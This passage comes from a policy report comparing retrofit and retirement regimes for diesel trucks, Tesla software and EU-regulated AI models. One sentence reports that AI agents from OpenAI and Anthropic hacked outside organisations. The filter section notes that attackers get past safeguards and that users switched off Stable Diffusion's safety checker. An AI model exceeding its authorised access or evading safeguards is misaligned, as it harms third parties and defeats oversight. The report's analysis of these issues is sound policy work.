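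An owner could avoid buying the filter by replacing the truck early. Suppose a filter cost $20,000 and added nothing to the truck's resale value. An owner who kept the truck for eight more years would pay $2,500 a year for the filter, but one who planned to sell after two years would pay $10,000 a year and might do better to replace the truck right away. A retrofit order can therefore speed up replacement, which counters the Gruenspecht effect, because it raises the cost of keeping an old vehicle rather than the cost of buying a new one.

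CARB softened the order several times. It postponed the filter deadlines during the recession and expected its changes to cut the total cost of compliance by about 60%, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Fleets of up to three trucks could fit their filters in stages, and in April 2014 CARB gave them still more time.

That help was unfair to owners who had already paid. Lawson, a trucking company that had complied on time, sued to void the 2014 changes, arguing that they favored competitors that had not complied. In 2018 a California appeals court agreed that CARB had not properly assessed the effects of the changes. Owners also learn to delay complying if a regulator often extends its deadlines.

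California exempts trucks driven less than 1,000 miles a year in the state if their owners report odometer readings, according to Land Line's *Truck engines older than model year 2010 banned in California*. The exemption avoids the mistake of the Bay Area buyback, which paid full price for cars that people hardly drove.

### How the state finds an old truck

California enforces the rule through vehicle registration, which a truck needs to operate legally. Its Department of Motor Vehicles began checking compliance in January 2020 for vehicles from model year 2000 and earlier, and had extended the checks to model years 2008–2010 by January 2023. CARB can also place a hold on the registration of a truck that doesn't comply.

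Owners have to prove that they comply. United Contractors, a trade association, warned its members that the department would refuse to register lighter trucks missing from CARB's database until their owners provided proof. Owners had not needed to report those trucks before, so even those who had followed the rules could be refused registration.

CARB can use the same records to measure compliance. CARB's *Enforcement Data* describes how staff group vehicles by registered address to work out each fleet's size. They estimate an engine's age from the vehicle's age, since the engine is usually one year older.

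California can enforce this through registration for only about 400,000 of the nearly one million trucks the rule affects, because the rest are registered elsewhere. The state has to catch those through roadside inspections or checks on the companies that use them. An owner can also sell a banned truck in a state with no such rule, where it will keep polluting.

### What the filters did at the Port of Oakland

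The best measurements come from trucks that carry containers to and from the Port of Oakland. A separate CARB rule set earlier deadlines for these trucks. By the start of 2010, owners had to replace trucks from 1994 to 2003 or fit them with filters, and trucks from before 1994 could not enter the port.

Owners paid only part of the cost. According to Berkeley Lab's *Study of Port of Oakland Truck Emissions Reported at Hearing*, public bodies contributed $25 million towards filters for more than 1,300 trucks, or roughly $19,000 each. At the start of 2014, a second phase of the rule began requiring engines from 2007 or later, so many of these filters were used at the port for only about four years.

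Preble and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Particle Filters and Selective Catalytic Reduction*, sampled the exhaust plumes of about 1,400 trucks as they drove towards the port. Between 2009 and 2013, the share of trucks with a filter rose from 2% to 99%, and the median engine age fell from 11 years to 6. According to CARB's *Study finds truck fleet clean-up dramatically decreases engine emissions*, emissions of black carbon, the main component of diesel soot, fell by 76%, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, fell by 53%. Both figures measure pollution per unit of fuel, so a change in the amount of port traffic cannot explain the falls.

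Soot filters do little about nitrogen oxides, so most of that second reduction must have come from newer engines. Engines from 2010–2013 had both a filter and selective catalytic reduction, a system that breaks down nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. They emitted 92% less black carbon and 69% less nitrogen oxides than engines from 2004–2006 without either. To help burn off the soot, many filters also convert some of the exhaust into nitrogen dioxide, which is harmful to breathe.

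Soot emissions then stopped falling. By 2015, black carbon was 73% below its 2009 level, no better than in 2013, while nitrogen oxide emissions were 70% below theirs. The margins of error are wide, but some filters had failed. The researchers suggested that the port would need more durable filters and programmes to maintain and repair them.

A few failed filters can greatly increase total soot. Suppose 100 trucks have filters that each remove 90% of the soot. If five filters stop working entirely, total soot rises by 45%, and those five trucks produce about a third of it. A registration check based on the engine's age would miss all five. Retrofits like these need regular exhaust tests, which California has since introduced for heavy trucks.

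A rule is also easier to enforce at a port than across a whole state, because port staff can turn trucks away at the gate. So the 99% figure probably overstates how well owners elsewhere complied.

### The defect in Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles.

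NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially said to have been in use. Investigators set many of them aside, for example because another driver was at fault or the evidence was unclear, but 467 fitted one of three patterns:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The car struck a vehicle, object or person ahead | 211 |
| The car lost its grip, often on a wet road | 145 |
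| The driver seems to have turned off Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 |

The crashes in the first row killed 14 people. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. Most drivers braked late or not at all, even though they had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that these checks were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot also resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving.

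This evidence does not show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes serious enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags open in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA based its finding mainly on how many crashes an attentive driver could have avoided.

### A fix sent over the air

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla said it did not agree with the agency's analysis but would recall the cars to settle the investigation. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars in the United States, some built as early as 2012. Tesla delivered the fix as a free software update, so owners did not have to return their cars.

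NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- a setting that let drivers turn on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, so that cancelling Autosteer would also cancel cruise control and slow the car noticeably
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways
- closer monitoring just after the driver turned on Autopilot
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
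- larger and more prominent warnings in the Model 3 and Model Y.

The update spread much faster than people replaced Windows XP. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 1,821,966 cars, or 90%, by its first quarterly report and 98.8% by the end of 2025, leaving 23,728 without the update. Tesla recorded none of the two million cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is implausible, so some of those 23,728 are probably no longer in use.

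### Whether the fix worked

The completion rate doesn't measure how well a fix works. If a fix reaches a share *f* of the cars and prevents a share *e* of the crashes those cars would otherwise have, it prevents *f* × *e* of all crashes, assuming that every car carries the same risk. For Autopilot, *f* is 0.988, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of *e*.

On 25 April 2024, within months of the recall, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the recall had fixed the defect (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Cars with the updated software had already been in 20 crashes of the same three types. When NHTSA's engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software.

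The single-pull setting was also off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Phil Koopman, who researches automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with.

Twenty crashes among nearly two million cars cannot show whether the crash rate fell. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each week with and without the fix. Tesla's first reply is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), so outsiders cannot calculate the crash rates. The investigation was still open in October 2025, when CBT News reported on a separate one into Tesla's more advanced driving software.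 NHTSA does not appear to have published a result by early December 2026.

A software fix is more likely to work when it does not rely on drivers to change their habits. Some 2023 Teslas could lose power steering because excess voltage damaged a circuit board. Tesla sent out a software fix, complaints fell noticeably, and NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, according to 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026).

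Full control of the vehicles does not guarantee that a fix will work either. Waymo runs its own driverless taxis and updated their software in November 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into that fix, and CBT News reported that most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo completed it. Driver inattention could not explain these incidents, but the count alone does not show whether the rate per mile had fallen.

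### When the computer is too old

The computer in each Tesla limits what software the car can run. In 2019 Tesla introduced Hardware 3, a computer it said would be powerful enough for a car to drive without supervision. Some owners paid between 8,000 and 15,000 dollars for Tesla's Full Self-Driving package, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). Tesla introduced a faster computer, Hardware 4, in 2023.

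In April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that the company's older Hardware 3 computer could not support unsupervised driving. 刘 (2026) reports in *数百万辆特斯拉HW3也可以用上FSD V14了，中国车型是否同步升级？* that Hardware 3 can read about 48 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 384 for Hardware 4. If a car made 20 driving decisions a second and had to read its whole driving model from memory each time, the model could be no larger than 2.4 gigabytes on Hardware 3, compared with 19.2 on Hardware 4. An estimated 3.5 to 4 million cars worldwide have Hardware 3.

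Musk promised owners who had bought the package either a new computer or a discount on a new car. He planned to do the upgrades at small workshops in major cities. 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026) describes how a private team fitted Hardware 4 to a 2022 Model 3. The team changed the computer, modified some of the car's software and had to replace every camera. Only the first camera was working when the team announced its success, so the project shows that the upgrade is possible but not that it can yet be done on millions of cars.

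An outside analyst estimated that Tesla might charge 3,000 to 5,000 dollars for such an upgrade. At that price, converting every Hardware 3 car would cost 10.5 to 20 billion dollars. If one owner in five had bought the package, converting only those cars would cost 2.1 to 4 billion. In 2020, Tesla promised a smaller exchange, with free replacement computers for some Chinese cars that it had delivered with an older version than their documents listed.

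So far, Hardware 3 owners have received only software. On 29 June 2026 Tesla began to release V14 Lite, their first major update in more than a year. Tesla made it by distillation, training a small model to imitate the larger one that runs on Hardware 4. The update added automatic parking and smoother driving, but the driver must still supervise. By July, Tesla had not said whether Chinese owners would get it.

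The physical upgrade has made no visible progress. Tesla gave no timetable at its July results meeting, according to Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026). In October it skipped a popular shareholder question about the upgrade (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026). On 3 December Musk told shareholders that Hardware 3 owners could transfer their package to a new car and get a discount, but he gave no amounts or dates. Schock's *Tesla HW3* (2026) concludes that the upgrade is practically ruled out, although Tesla has not formally withdrawn it.

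A transfer would give the owner a better car but would not retire the old one, which someone else would probably buy. The new car would not drive unsupervised at first either, because Tesla does not plan to release that ability to customers until the second quarter of 2027.

### What makes a retrofit enforceable

No regulator appears to have ordered Tesla's hardware promise, unlike the other two cases. A missing feature in an older computer is not necessarily a safety defect, so disappointed owners must rely on Tesla's goodwill or go to court.

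| | California's truck rule | Autopilot recall | Hardware 3 upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Each owner | Tesla | Tesla, by its own promise |
| How to find each vehicle | State registration | Tesla's records | Tesla's records |
| How the change reaches it | A workshop | The internet | A workshop |
| Pressure to comply | Loss of registration | Federal recall law and fines | Customers' complaints and possible lawsuits |
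| Who pays | Owners, with some public grants | Tesla | Unsettled |

CARB can enforce its rule without a connection to any truck's engine because it can identify most owners in the state and take away something they need. The order also doesn't depend on the truck's maker, since another company can supply the filter if the maker goes out of business.

The recall required almost nothing of Tesla's customers, which explains its high completion rate. But only Tesla could write and deliver the fix, and it also held most of the data needed to evaluate it. NHTSA can put pressure on Tesla, which faced fines of up to $135.8 million if it did not answer questions about the recall, according to NBC Connecticut. A maker that delivers a fix over the internet can also alter it later the same way. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after a driver turns on Autopilot, and NHTSA asked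 why.

A software fix costs little more for two million cars than for two thousand, so a maker can afford to provide it free. A physical retrofit adds about the same cost for every vehicle, so whoever has to pay has a reason to delay. California reduced that resistance with grants, which cost public money, and extensions, which prolonged the pollution.

A fix also leaves the rest of the old system unchanged. Diesel filters removed soot but not nitrogen oxides, and Tesla's recall strengthened the checks on drivers without making Autopilot better at recognising obstacles. Filters around an old AI model are similarly limited because they don't change its weights. V14 Lite goes further by replacing the driving model, but it still has to fit the old computer. California used both filters, to cut soot within a few years, and newer engines, to deal with the remaining pollution later.

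## Legal treatment of AI models already on the market

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, mostly gives existing products extra time to comply or exempts them, whereas California ordered truck owners to clean up engines they had already bought. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the EU amended part of Article 111, which contains these concessions, through the Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026.

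The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o or Llama, can do many kinds of task. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and is often built on a general-purpose model. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

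### The dates in Article 111

Most of the dates in the table come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The first and last rows list older provisions that the Omnibus did not change. The last row is based on the copy of Article 111 in *EU AI Act*.

| What was on the EU market | Before | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
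| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
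| Parts of the EU's own large databases, such as those for border control | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |

The marking duty comes closest of these to a retrofit order, and it gave providers only four months to comply. The high-risk exemption does not cover practices that the Act bans outright.

### Older general-purpose models

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. None of these duties requires a developer to retire a model because a safer one exists.

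Most of the hosted models that qualify for the extra time will be retired before it ends. Every OpenAI and Anthropic model released before August 2025 in the earlier table of service lives has left its developer's API or is due to leave by 14 January 2027. Llama will still be on people's machines when the deadline arrives in August 2027, so the deadline may matter most for open-weight models.

Some newer versions may also qualify for the later deadline. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as a single model. A developer that released a model in January 2025 and trained it further in 2026 would therefore seem to have until August 2027 for both versions, so making the model safer would not bring the deadline forward. GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off,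 so it qualifies only if OpenAI built it from the same run as an earlier model.

Developers cannot always correct an old model's training, as with the illegal images in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data. Under the guidelines, developers of models from before August 2025 need not retrain a model or make it "unlearn" data if they cannot undo what they did in the past, if some information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each case in their copyright policy and training-data summary.

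A developer may therefore leave a known fault in the weights as long as it discloses the fault. This concession covers only retraining and unlearning, and does not appear to excuse the developer of a systemic-risk model from reducing the danger in other ways, such as by adding filters. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

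### How the exemption can reward leaving a system unchanged

Suppose that in June 2027 a firm starts selling a program that ranks job applicants. The rules for recruitment systems start on 2 December 2027, so the program is exempt. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the exemption depends on when the first copy went on sale, so the firm could still sell identical copies to new customers in 2035 without certifying them. This exemption is broader than the one in car exhaust standards, which covers old cars but not new cars of an old design.

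In 2028 the firm considers replacing the model inside the program with one that treats applicants more fairly. The work would cost 50,000 euros and bring in 120,000 euros from extra sales, a gain of 70,000 euros. But if this counts as a significant change, the firm must also meet all the high-risk requirements, at a cost of, say, 200,000 euros. It would then lose 130,000 euros by replacing the model, so it keeps the old one.

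A fixed deadline would remove this incentive. If the firm had to meet the requirements by 2030 to stay in business, it would have to pay the 200,000 euros with or without the new model, and the improvement would still be worth 70,000 euros. The firm would face such a deadline if it intended the program for town councils as well as private employers.

Article 111 does not define a significant change. The Act's original preamble equates it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider planned for in the system's first official assessment. An exempt system may never have had that assessment, so it is unclear whether replacing a system's underlying model always counts as a significant change.

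The answer matters because a firm that built its program on one of Anthropic's hosted models might have to replace the model after little more than a year, and could then lose the exemption. A firm that used a downloaded copy of Llama could keep both indefinitely. The rule may encourage firms to build on models that nobody can withdraw.

The exemption also rewards firms for getting a product out early, since one lawful sale by 1 December 2027 is enough to qualify. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026, so the Omnibus gave them 16 more months. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU.

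Competition will limit the harm this exemption does in some markets, because employers may prefer a certified product and a program left unchanged for five years may fall far behind its rivals. The exemption is likely to do more harm where customers rarely change supplier, as with equipment built into a hospital.

### The case for exempting old systems

There are good reasons for the law to be lenient with existing systems. A hospital that lawfully bought a system in 2026 planned its work and budget around it. If the supplier could not afford to certify the system, or had gone out of business, the hospital might lose a useful tool and have nothing better to replace it.

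Cost was the main reason for the delay. The Omnibus's preamble says that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A firm that had to comply before the standards existed might pay to redesign its product and then have to redesign it again. An old system can also cost more to assess than a new one if nobody kept full records of how it was built.

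A single cut-off date also makes the law easier to follow. The date of the first sale determines whether all identical copies are exempt, so customers don't need to work this out for their own copy. Without this rule, two hospitals using the same program could have different obligations because one bought it a month later.

These arguments justify a delay better than a permanent exemption. Once standards exist, a fixed deadline also gives firms certainty, and the EU set one for public authorities. A faulty program that wrongly rejects a job applicant does as much harm when a private employer uses it as when a public authority does. A permanent exemption is easier to defend for a system with few users and little potential for harm, because certification could cost more than it is worth.

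### Powers to withdraw or recall a model

Under the Act, withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply. Recalling one means getting it back from the organisations that use it or stopping them from using it.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer, and can make any resulting promises legally binding. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

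In an emergency, the European Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The second condition could be hard to meet for a model released before August 2025, because its developer has until August 2027 to comply.

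National authorities can order systems that present a risk withdrawn or recalled, according to SpringLex's *Article 79*. They can do the same when the provider of a high-risk system persistently fails to fix problems with its paperwork, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*. The Omnibus gives these powers to the Commission's AI Office for most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT.

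Authorities may well be unable to use these powers against an exempt high-risk system. Under the wording of Article 111, the whole Act, not just its high-risk requirements, applies to the operators of such systems only after a significant design change. Read literally, this would leave authorities with only the Act's outright bans and other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

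The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before then, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 developers, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

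The first serious test of the EU's AI rules concerns new models. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. As of early December 2026, no order to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model appears to have become public.

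### What the powers can do about open weights

The EU AI Act applies to downloadable models as well as hosted ones. Uploading a model to a public site such as Hugging Face counts as placing it on the market, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Developers of free and open-source models need not provide technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

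Llama probably does not qualify for the relief. The guidelines exclude licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need such permission to use Llama. Meta also used nearly 4 × 10^25 calculations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, well above the threshold for systemic risk. Unless Meta persuades the Commission otherwise, it will have to assess and reduce that model's risks from August 2027, even though it no longer supports Llama.

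The Commission could ask Meta to remove its own files, but other people's copies would remain, as they did when Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Someone who re-uploads a model would probably not become its provider under the Act. Under the guidelines, even someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

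The EU can also regulate what people do with a model. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned the use of AI systems to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers people running old downloaded models as well as those using new apps, but authorities have to identify users before they can enforce it. The Omnibus requires less of developers who have given up control of a model. If people bypass the model's safeguards, the developer's corrective measures need only be reasonable given how it released the model.

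### The American withdrawal order of June 2026

The United States has shown how quickly a government can take a hosted model out of use. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export-control powers. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, the German broadcaster DW reported.

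Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Customers did not get the usual 60 days' notice. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

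The government could act this fast partly because few people had to approve the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to. A mistaken order could therefore cut off customers just as quickly.

The US order covered Anthropic's most advanced models because officials feared that foreign militaries could misuse their abilities, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). It was not meant to retire old models and did not affect Anthropic's older ones, so some customers probably went back to them. The same order would have been much less effective against an open-weight model.

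California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, passed two relevant laws in 2025, but neither as enacted requires a developer to retire a model because it is old. Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety report when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one, so an unchanged model needs no new report. Senate Bill 243 requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, whichever model they use, and a company can meet this requirement by adding safeguards around an old model. Other states may have stricter rules.

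## Which retirement tools reach which AI models

The American order of June 2026 worked within a day because Anthropic ran the models itself. Whether other retirement tools work also depends mainly on who runs the models.

| Tool | Provider's app | Provider's API | Open weights on a rented service | Self-hosted or built into a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown with notice | Yes | Yes, apart from private arrangements | That host's customers only | No |
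| Automatic upgrade | Yes | Yes | That host's customers only | Only if the maker controls updates |
| Higher prices for old versions | Only through dearer subscriptions | Yes | Yes, but customers can change host | No |
| Credits for switching | Little use, as users have no code to rewrite | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody can confirm deletion |
| Protective filters | Yes | Yes | If the host runs them | If the user agrees |
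| Duties on hosts and download sites | No | Partner clouds only | Yes, within the law's reach | New downloads only |
| Hardware replacement | No | No | No | Mainly devices with a built-in model |

### Shutdown with notice

Only the provider has to act to shut down a hosted model. The provider may lose some customers, and the rest have to pay to switch. Customers can't ignore the shutdown, but some can delay it. For example, Microsoft plans to run customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until October 2027, a year after its last date for the ordinary model.

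Longer notice may help customers switch in time, but the evidence is limited. Kim found that when Anthropic gave 60 to 76 days' notice, 79–97% of the code changes came after the shutdown. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building chatbots, only 14% did. But with about six months' notice, the share was still 59–97%. The 14% figure comes from a single case, and developers may have planned that move early because it meant rewriting their programs.

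A firm shutdown date also seems to matter. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash by two months, and Kim saw no rush to switch before or after either the original or the new date.

Switching to a new model late, after the shutdown, doesn't make the shutdown less effective as a safety measure, because the old model has already stopped answering. But software that still relies on the old model can break. Kim's reviewers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs. Some failures were hard to notice. For example, an app for identifying dog breeds began to answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

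Providers can also restrict a model without retiring it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend in *Deployment Corrections* that developers prepare a range of measures: blocking certain users, limiting the number of requests, removing features, banning risky uses and, finally, shutting the model down. In one of their scenarios, a developer limits requests from everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. They say that such restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-source models, and advise developers of the most advanced models to keep control of access.

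### Automatic upgrades

Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose to upgrade when a new default model appears, only when the old one retires, or never. Those who choose never to upgrade can't keep the old model past its retirement date, so their software stops working that day. Customers with reserved capacity don't get these options and must switch models themselves.

A host can redirect requests with less disruption if the replacement model costs the same and works with existing code. Databricks, which sells access to other developers' models, requires both in its *AI models maintenance policy* before it redirects customers, which it does when a developer gives too little notice. In 2026 it sent requests for Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro for about ten weeks to give customers more time.

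An upgrade costs the provider little, but customers bear the risk that the new model behaves worse. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for judging providers, such as whether they repeat and republish their safety tests after an update and whether they describe changes in what the model refuses to do.

### Higher prices for old versions

A provider can also raise an old model's price before retiring it. AWS's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* lists an ordinary price of $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million received. On 1 December 2025, the price doubled to $6 and $30 for what AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* calls "public extended access".

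Whether a higher price makes a customer switch depends on how much the customer uses the model. The firm in the first example would lose 2,600 dollars by switching, so an extra charge of about 145 dollars a month over 18 months would change its decision. Doubling the price would add that much only if the firm already spent about 145 dollars a month on the old model. The small business that paid 19 dollars a month for GPT-3.5 Turbo would pay 57 dollars more if the price doubled for three months, the minimum length of AWS's higher-price period. The business would be unlikely to spend 500 dollars on a developer to avoid that charge.

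Large customers with private price agreements or reserved capacity keep their existing terms and avoid the increase, according to HKU SPACE's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*, a copy of an AWS article. AWS does not appear to have published how many customers left because of the higher price. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the policy for models launched since 7 September 2026, no longer mentions a higher-price period.

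Ordinary price cuts on new models have a similar effect. VentureBeat noted that GPT-4o cost more per input token than the newer and more capable GPT-5.1.

### Credits for switching

A switching credit pays the user to replace the old model early, as Cash for Clunkers did with old cars. The firm in the first example needs at least 2,600 dollars to switch, and switching would prevent 3,600 dollars of harm to other people over 18 months, so a credit of 2,600 dollars looks worthwhile.

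Now suppose that 1,000 firms claim it, of which 700 would have switched anyway.

| | Credit paid to all 1,000 firms | Credit paid only to the other 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments | 2.6 million dollars | 780,000 dollars |
| Additional retirements | 300 | 300 |
| Payment per additional retirement | 8,667 dollars | 2,600 dollars |
| Harm prevented | 1.08 million dollars | 1.08 million dollars |

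The first scheme fails because it spends more than twice the value of the harm it prevents, while the second passes. At this price, a scheme passes only if at least 72% of the payments go to firms that would otherwise have kept the old model.

The first scheme loses money for the taxpayer but not for society as a whole, because the 700 firms still have the money they received. If we count their gain, society is 300,000 dollars better off. That net benefit disappears if raising the money through taxes costs the economy more than about 12 cents per dollar, or if the scheme is expensive to run.

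The main difficulty is identifying the 300 firms, because a provider's records show who still uses an old model but not who plans to leave it. The scheme could require several months of steady use before the announcement, to exclude firms that signed up just to claim the credit. It could also start only after the quickest users had left, but firms that expected a credit might then delay switching to get it.

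If a provider has already set a shutdown date, a credit prevents harm only by getting users to switch sooner. Credits would be most useful for models that nobody can order shut down, such as downloaded ones. But a firm that surrenders its model file can keep a copy or download the file again. If more than 83 of the 300 firms in the second scheme secretly kept using the old model as much as before, even that scheme would cost more than its benefits were worth. People who had never used the model could also download it for free and hand it in for 2,600 dollars.

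A scheme could instead pay in instalments for measured use of the replacement. This would exclude people who never switched, but a firm could still run the old model alongside the new one.

AI companies already give credits, but mainly to win new customers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power*, AI companies offer start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator 500,000 dollars each in credits, hoping to tie young firms to their products. OpenAI offers customers of its retiring models a migration guide and a coding tool that can make the changes, but its retirement policy does not mention a credit.

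A public subsidy could also benefit the largest supplier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that a dominant developer may respond to a subsidy by raising its fee and making its AI model less open, so firms use it less than before.

### What a filter can repair

A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that checks a user's request before the main model receives it or checks the answer before the user sees it. It can block the exchange or send it to a safer model, as OpenAI did with some sensitive GPT-4o conversations.

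Filters can be cheap. AWS charges 7 cents per million tokens read and 20 cents per million written for GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, a filter model from OpenAI. Using it to check all the requests and answers of the small business above would cost roughly a dollar or two a month.

A filter works best against harm that is recognisable in the text, such as instructions for self-harm. It is much less useful against mistakes that look ordinary, such as a wrong medicine dose. To catch that mistake, the filter would need to work out the right dose, and a filter that could do this reliably could answer the question in the model's place. Flattery is also hard to filter, because each reply may look harmless even if months of them are harmful.

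Recent evaluations show that filters have improved but still have faults. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a filter that performs about as well as models at least 23 times its size but still has trouble with harmless trigger words and role-play. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that one leading filter often misjudged innocent questions such as how to kill a mosquito. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that some filters did far worse on newly written prompts than on public tests, which suggests that published scores can overstate how well filters work.

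False alarms matter because most conversations are harmless. If 1,000 of a million conversations are dangerous, a filter that catches 90% of those but also blocks 5% of the rest will stop 900 dangerous conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones. Over 98% of the conversations it blocks are therefore harmless. A provider can reduce the annoyance by sending suspicious requests to a newer model instead of refusing them.

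Filters also become outdated. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), many are trained on a fixed list of harms and need retraining to cover new ones. The paper's own model is designed to accept new categories without retraining. Bengio and colleagues write that attackers still often get past safeguards, even though developers increasingly use several layers of them.

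A fine-tuned update goes further than a filter because it changes the model's weights. It can train an old model to refuse dangerous requests more often or to flatter people less. But it may also change behaviour that customers rely on, so they have to test the model almost as if it were new. Fine-tuning is also a weak way to remove dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material before training can be ten times as effective as adding defences afterwards at preventing later misuse through fine-tuning. An old model would have to be retrained to get that protection.

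### Why a self-hosting user can decline a retrofit

People who run a model themselves can refuse both kinds of retrofit because the old file still works without them. The developer can include a filter in the download, but users can switch it off, as many did with Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

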